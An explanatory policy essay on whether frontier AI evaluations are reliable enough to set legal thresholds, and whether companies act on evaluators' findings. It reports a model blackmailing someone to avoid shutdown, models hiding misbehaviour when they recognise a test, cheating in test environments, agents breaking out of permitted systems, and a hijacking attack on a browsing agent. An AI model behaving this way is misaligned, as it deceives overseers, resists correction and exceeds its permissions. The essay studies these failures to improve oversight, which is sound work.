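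A company could also game the test more directly. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where leading models scored in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could improve its score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) warns more broadly that as models and companies learn what evaluators look for, a model's measured behaviour can diverge from its behaviour in use.

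The time horizon is more reliable as a measure of progress over several years. METR (2026), a January note by one of the measure's main authors, defends the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled every six or seven months, but says it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. An error by a factor of two or three hardly affects a trend that runs from seconds to hours, but a law that decides whether a particular model can be sold needs much more precision.

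### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it realises it is being tested, a capability researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release.

Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 10% of the tasks it believes are real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, evaluators will see the behaviour in only 1% of their runs. The model would pass a legal limit of 2%, but its users would encounter the behaviour ten times as often as the evaluators did.

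METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says evaluators now have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave elsewhere, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam went further, writing in a statement NPR quoted in September that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

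Some evidence is reassuring. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that current models don't seem to game their tasks for any goal that lasts much beyond the task. METR also took some comfort that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection, even though its result would count as a clear improvement under a pass mark.

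IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends a minimum standard for how well outsiders can monitor models' chains of thought, because much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading them. A law could require that standard without setting a score.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In 2025, Anthropic gave each of several models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off other options. The experiment showed that a model could resort to blackmail in certain circumstances, but did not estimate how often it would. That July, UK AISI criticised many tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions.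 If a law banned any model that blackmailed someone in a test, whether a model was banned would depend heavily on how hard the testers tried to produce blackmail.

### From the test to real use

Even an honest model can perform very differently outside a test. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can mark. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks, so a model with a ten-hour horizon for software might have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes for this kind of work.

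These results suggest that a test score can overstate what a model will do in an ordinary job. Weak elicitation makes scores understate it, so no single correction would work for every model.

Mallen told NPR that it's "very difficult" to make sure results are informative about settings evaluators haven't tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as evaluators move from a single model to a system with tools and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. Conrad Stosz of Transluce found it hard to say at any given time whether evaluations were sufficient, but he still considers them among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety.

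More access would solve only part of this. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the companies' new access programmes produce useful results. Too little time does cause errors, and SecureBio got only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. But METR had GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a special version of the model, and still couldn't produce a reliable number. It needed longer tasks that were harder to cheat on.

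### What a law can require without a pass mark

Supporters of compulsory testing can accept nearly all of this and still want a law. Laws often require companies to investigate a risk and report what they find, without requiring a particular result. An AI law could give evaluators a right of access and require them to publish their methods and state how uncertain their results are. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that imperfect evaluations are far better than policymaking without evidence. He says readers first need to know exactly what the evaluators did, how they did it and what they found, and many companies don't publish enough for that.

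A duty to state uncertainty helps only if evaluators calculate it correctly. According to Future Ethics, NIST has found that when evaluators do report confidence intervals, they often use methods that don't match the quantity they are estimating. They also confuse a model's score on a particular set of questions with how it would do on similar questions in general. A regulator could require evaluators to publish their raw results so that others can check the calculations.

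Compulsory testing might also improve the science. METR can't test every model. When it updated its list in May, it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. If every developer's models had to take some of the same tests, researchers could compare models properly and find out which tests have predictive value. An auditor could also run each test twice, as *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes, once with a standard set-up and once with the company's own tools, and report both results.

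More testing could make the tests worse if companies started training their models to pass them. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Outsiders could check such a benchmark, but developers could also train on it. Classifying the benchmark would make that harder, but would also prevent outsiders from judging its quality. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments, which might avoid this tradeoff. If the method keeps an evaluator's questions secret during the test, she could later replace them and publish the old ones for outsiders to check.

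### Two rules applied to GPT-5.6 Sol

Suppose a law barred developers from releasing a model with a 50% time horizon above 16 hours until a regulator had approved its safeguards. A higher limit would be of little use, because METR can't reliably measure longer horizons. OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 Sol without approval if its time horizon were taken to be 11.3 hours, but not if it were taken to be 71 or 270 hours.

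The law could specify that cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard method. But then a model that cheated more would get a lower score and pass more easily. Even under that method, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. A regulator could not show that the horizon was above 16 hours, and OpenAI could not show that it was below.

Now suppose the law has no pass mark. It requires OpenAI to:

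1. give a qualified outside evaluator the final model and a version without safeguards for at least 20 business days;
2. let the evaluator publish her methods, including how she defined and scored cheating;
3. let her publish every reasonable estimate, with its uncertainty;
4. explain publicly why it decided to release the model, and what evidence it relied on.

METR could have published the same three figures and the same warning that none was robust. OpenAI would have had no right to block METR's conclusions and would have had to explain why a model with an unknown time horizon was safe to release. A regulator could then have asked for the benchmark scores METR relied on, or for a new test with longer tasks.

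This rule handles the uncertainty much better, but OpenAI could still publish a weak explanation and release the model the same day. The LessWrong essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* criticizes AI evaluation for having no clear standards that companies must meet "or else", and a duty to explain would do little to address that criticism.

A sensible compromise would be to make the company use the safeguards for a dangerous level of ability whenever the evaluator can't rule that level out, until better evidence arrives. OpenAI would then have a reason to pay for longer tasks and to stop its models from cheating. Some harmless models would get unnecessary safeguards, and others might face the kind of delay that makes companies oppose government review, but these drawbacks are smaller than those of a ban based on an untrusted test result.

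### What would justify a binding threshold

Independent teams should be able to agree on a score before a legislature makes it decisive. If three teams tested the same ten models without seeing one another's results and disagreed about whether three of them were above the limit, a company's right to sell its model could depend on which team it hired. Teams should also agree on models near the limit, because almost any test can separate a very weak model from a very strong one.

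The scores should also predict what happens after the test. Before each release, evaluators could publish the probability of an incident, such as the model breaking out of its permitted environment within six months. If they gave a 20% chance to each of 50 models, about ten should break out. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of check, but smaller incidents are common enough. OpenAI alone told California about more than 80 losses of control during testing.

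Events in the summer of 2026 provided an informal check of this kind. In June, METR called OpenAI's detection of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour a reassuring sign that the company could catch catastrophic misalignment, citing its extensive internal monitoring. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood later found serious flaws in the monitoring system. This doesn't prove METR wrong, because it hadn't predicted that there would be no such incident. But its observation that the model exploited its test environment now looks more useful than any of the three time horizons.

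Evaluators don't yet claim the reliability that a binding threshold would need. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five tasks over ten business days and said it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

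A legislature could act sooner on dangers that an evaluator has directly demonstrated. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network and a second team reproduces the attack, evaluators can conclude that it has this ability without fitting a curve. A law could require stronger safeguards after such a result, but it shouldn't treat a failure to break in as proof that the model is safe.

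## Do evaluation findings change what companies do?

An evaluation finding, even one that a second team has reproduced, improves safety only if someone acts on it. Companies sometimes act within days, but outsiders often can't tell whether a company fixed the problem, decided it didn't matter or never read the report.

Four researchers tried to measure this in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published on 18 November 2026. One of them, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 paper arguing that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit. They narrowed down the public record like this:

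1. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. They classed 211 of these as adverse. Such a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
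3. Of the adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a "specific and proportionate" response. This meant a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, which the company had documented publicly with explicit attribution.

They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They also found some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but binding action in only one of those cases.

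### Why 86% isn't the share that companies ignored

Suppose an evaluator publishes a way around a model's biology filter. The company then retrains the filter, but its next system card mentions only "general improvements to our safeguards". Even if the new filter works perfectly, the finding would count as having no response, because the company neither described a specific fix nor credited the evaluator.

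Companies have reasons to keep quiet about fixes. A detailed description of a fix can help attackers look for similar flaws, and if a company admits a flaw, plaintiffs may later cite the admission in a lawsuit, as they did against OpenAI in California.

If *s* is the share of the 154 findings that companies fixed silently, the true response rate is

(25 + 154*s*) / 179.

If companies disclosed every fix, they responded to 14% of the significant findings. If they also fixed half of the other 154 without saying so, the rate is 57%, and if they fixed all of them, it is 100%. The count alone can't rule out any of these rates. For the rate to reach half, companies would have had to fix 65 of the 154, or 42%, without saying so.

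Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" also requires judgement. Researchers might disagree about whether a new warning message is a proportionate answer to a jailbreak or a better filter is needed. This probably matters less than the silent fixes. If the researchers had been too strict in 20 cases, 134 findings (75%) would still lack a response.

The choice of reports could make companies look less responsive than they are. When a tester works with a company before a release, the two may fix a problem without anyone publishing it as an adverse finding. An academic who tests the public version may publish her results without contacting the company. CAISI has also partly stopped publishing, which keeps some of the government's findings, and any fixes that followed, out of the record. But companies could also look more responsive than they are, because they can redact some of the findings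 they like least and a documented fix may not work.

Officials took only one binding action because they had few laws to act under for most of the period. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules on frontier AI models became enforceable only in 2026.

The Belfer Center researchers find "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond to evaluation findings in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. The count supports that conclusion, which is serious, but it does not show that companies ignore 86% of the dangers evaluators find. No developer appears to have answered the study publicly by early December.

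### Fixes within days

The best-documented quick fix came in July 2025, when CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

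OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. This looks like the kind of response the Belfer researchers wanted to find, since the company described the problem, credited the tester and said what it did. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention CAISI testing the fix.

UK AISI repeatedly tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitored users, and OpenAI turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

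UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some led to product fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. It doesn't say how many led to each, or whether any led to no change. It also relays UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding an attack that worked across the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have caught and banned a real attacker.

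Private researchers can get quick fixes too. The security firm Zenity disclosed a flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June, according to SecurityWeek.

In each case, the testers could demonstrate the attack, the company could tell when it had stopped working, and the company didn't have to cancel a product. OpenAI also chose which successes to describe. The cases show that outside findings can change a company's safeguards very quickly, but not how often this happens.

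### A weak argument is harder to fix

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports concern a different kind of problem. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose low risk, and METR judges whether the evidence supports that argument. A company can't fix a bad argument in a day, and the right response may be a better study instead of a new safeguard. The Belfer definition of a response, which lists model changes and access restrictions, doesn't fit such findings well.

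In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revised version it received on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the revised version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version in content. The revision shows that Anthropic was willing to change its report while METR was still reviewing it.

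METR was much harsher in its review of 8 May, where it found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate. Anthropic had argued that it was very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer in the staff survey as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research dangerously before fully automating it. METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning.

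METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. With only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. The finding was about the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, so the company had no obvious reason to withdraw the model.

METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to take into account the changes Anthropic planned to make to that section, but its verdict stayed the same. METR expected the public report to change along the lines Anthropic had proposed, so the review probably led to some corrections, but they weren't enough to satisfy METR.

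Any effect of METR's criticism on Anthropic's next risk report, from August, is harder to trace. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with "noticeably less conviction", partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models. The lower conviction could reflect METR's criticism, more capable models or both. It is also doubtful that the rating stayed the same, since METR describes the February conclusion as "very low". METR published a review of the same section of the August report on 5 November, so Anthropic's argument at least got a second outside check.

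A company can make it much easier to see whether evaluation findings change what it does. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, along with details of OpenAI's follow-up, so readers can compare what METR recommended with what OpenAI did.

### Four written replies and no retest

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary users and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack. They randomly picked two of the chatbots to ask about a bombing and asked the other two about an attack on the electricity grid. All four supplied usable information in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The four companies replied to GAO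 on the record.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, responded in writing. Anthropic said the GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that no one should use them to rank the chatbots, and the GAO agreed. OpenAI asked which parts of the plans had come from ChatGPT and which from the investigators. The GAO pointed to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information an attacker could use.

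IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes what the companies said they had done since the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested their chatbots. Google pointed to ongoing improvements, while Anthropic and SpaceXAI said they had added or strengthened protections. OpenAI gave the most specific answer, saying it had replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and found that the model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. The GAO didn't verify this. Even if OpenAI is right, the improvement might have happened without the GAO's tests.

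Two companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. The GAO also didn't disclose which chatbot produced which results, to avoid helping anyone repeat the tests. Readers therefore can't match any company's improvements to the failures found on its platform.

### From a finding to a verified fix

Suppose the evaluator in the biology example sends the company her 20-point result on 1 June. Four further steps would make the finding much harder to ignore.

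An evaluator needs to give her findings to a named recipient with the power to act on them. If she tells only the scientist who arranged her access, he may be unable to delay the release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full report to the company and the public body that oversees its verifier. A business that uses the model would receive only the findings relevant to its system, without the developer's secrets. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the trust hadn't done so for the August report.

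The company then needs a deadline to reply, say 1 July. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a developer could state which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible for each, and when. For example, the company could write "our head of biosecurity will add a second filter by 20 July" rather than "we take this seriously." It should also be free to disagree, for instance by replying that the evaluator's confidence interval starts at about zero and that it will run a larger trial before deciding. Other scientists can assess a reply like that.

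Once the company has added the filter, the evaluator should repeat the original attack, try rewording it, and check that the filter hasn't broken something else. *Key Institutional Considerations* calls for such retesting to be proportionate and to include "checks for related regressions". A minor fix might take an afternoon to check, while a retrained model might need many of the original tests again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR about a similar cycle of testing, fixing and retesting.

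Safeguards can also fail long after they pass a test. Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which led the company to revise its view of one category of chemical and biological risk. A single retest can't catch later failures, such as someone accidentally switching off a filter.

Finally, someone has to publish the outcome. At the weakest level of disclosure that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes, the public learns only that a review took place, its purpose and its dates. That protects secrets, but a company could advertise the review while ignoring all its findings. A short statement could add, for example, that the evaluator reported a serious problem, the company changed its filter and the new filter passed a retest. This would reveal little to an attacker.

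Evaluators could time the publication of their findings as software security researchers do. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline gives the company both time and a reason to act. Publishing everything on a fixed date would be a bad idea in biology, because no patch could make a dangerous recipe harmless once it was published, but the evaluator could still publish whether the company had met its deadline.

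### Who can compel a response in medicine and aviation

The Belfer researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend borrowing those bodies' formal mechanisms for responding to findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up. American medicine and aviation provide two quite different models.

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns of a serious new risk from an approved medicine, it can require the manufacturer to address the risk on the label. The manufacturer has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label shouldn't change. If they still disagree after further discussion, the FDA can order the change. It can also require further studies of a known or suspected danger. A researcher who discovers a risk can therefore take her evidence to the FDA and doesn't have to persuade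 the manufacturer.

In aviation, the investigator and the regulator are separate. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. When it addresses a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the law gives the Secretary 90 days to say whether he will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and requires him to give reasons if he refuses. The board publishes the answers and judges whether they are acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Secretary's department, can then issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply.

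| | AI model under a US voluntary agreement | Medicine label in the US | Aviation safety recommendation in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must reply | Nobody, by law | The manufacturer | The Secretary of Transportation, if it is addressed to him |
| Deadline | None in law | 30 days | 90 days |
| Who can order a fix | Nobody, under the agreement | The FDA | The FAA |
| Who checks the result | The evaluator, if the company allows it | The FDA | The FAA checks compliance, and the board judges the response |
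| What the public sees | Whatever the evaluator can and does publish | The new label | The recommendation, the reply and the board's verdict |

CAISI and UK AISI resemble the accident board, except that nobody has to reply to them and they have no equivalent of the FAA to turn to. A duty to reply would be easier to copy than the FAA's power. It would put refusals on the record but leave the decision with the company, which should make it more acceptable to supporters of voluntary testing. The FRONTIER Act would set deadlines for replies to licensed verifiers. The European Commission already has a power closer to the FAA's, since it can require a provider to reduce a serious risk.

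A power to compel fixes works only if the regulator orders the right fix. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but it let the aircraft keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March. Regulators could make the same mistake with AI by ordering a filter for one jailbreak when the underlying weakness allows many others. AI models also change much more often than aircraft, so a regulator could spend 90 days on a version that the company has already replaced.

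### How to tell a silent fix from inaction

Evaluators and companies could answer much of the Belfer study's open question with records they probably already have. For each finding, a researcher would need to know when the company received it, who assessed it, what the company changed and in which version, and whether the original attack still worked afterwards. If the company changed nothing, the researcher would also need to know why, because the company may have overlooked the finding or sensibly decided not to fix a model it was about to retire.

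These records still wouldn't prove that the finding caused the change, because new models often have better safeguards anyway. An experiment could help, in which an evaluator finds 200 minor weaknesses in a model's filters, reports a random 100 to the company, holds back the others for a month, and then tests the next version. If 80 of the reported weaknesses and 50 of the unreported ones are gone, general improvement could explain the 50, and reporting raised the share eliminated by about 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 43.

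That figure could be too low, because a company that fixes the underlying cause will also stop some of the attacks it hasn't heard about. The evaluator couldn't ethically withhold dangerous findings from the company, so the experiment would work only for mild problems.

For serious findings, a confidential check of past cases would be better. A regulator could pick 40 of the 154 findings without a documented response at random and ask the companies for their records. In Europe, the AI Office could probably use its power to request information to get many of these records. If 20 of the 40 findings turned out to have been fixed silently, the true response rate for all 179 findings would probably be between about 45% and 68%, rather than anywhere from 14% to 100%. The regulator could publish that result without revealing any vulnerabilities.
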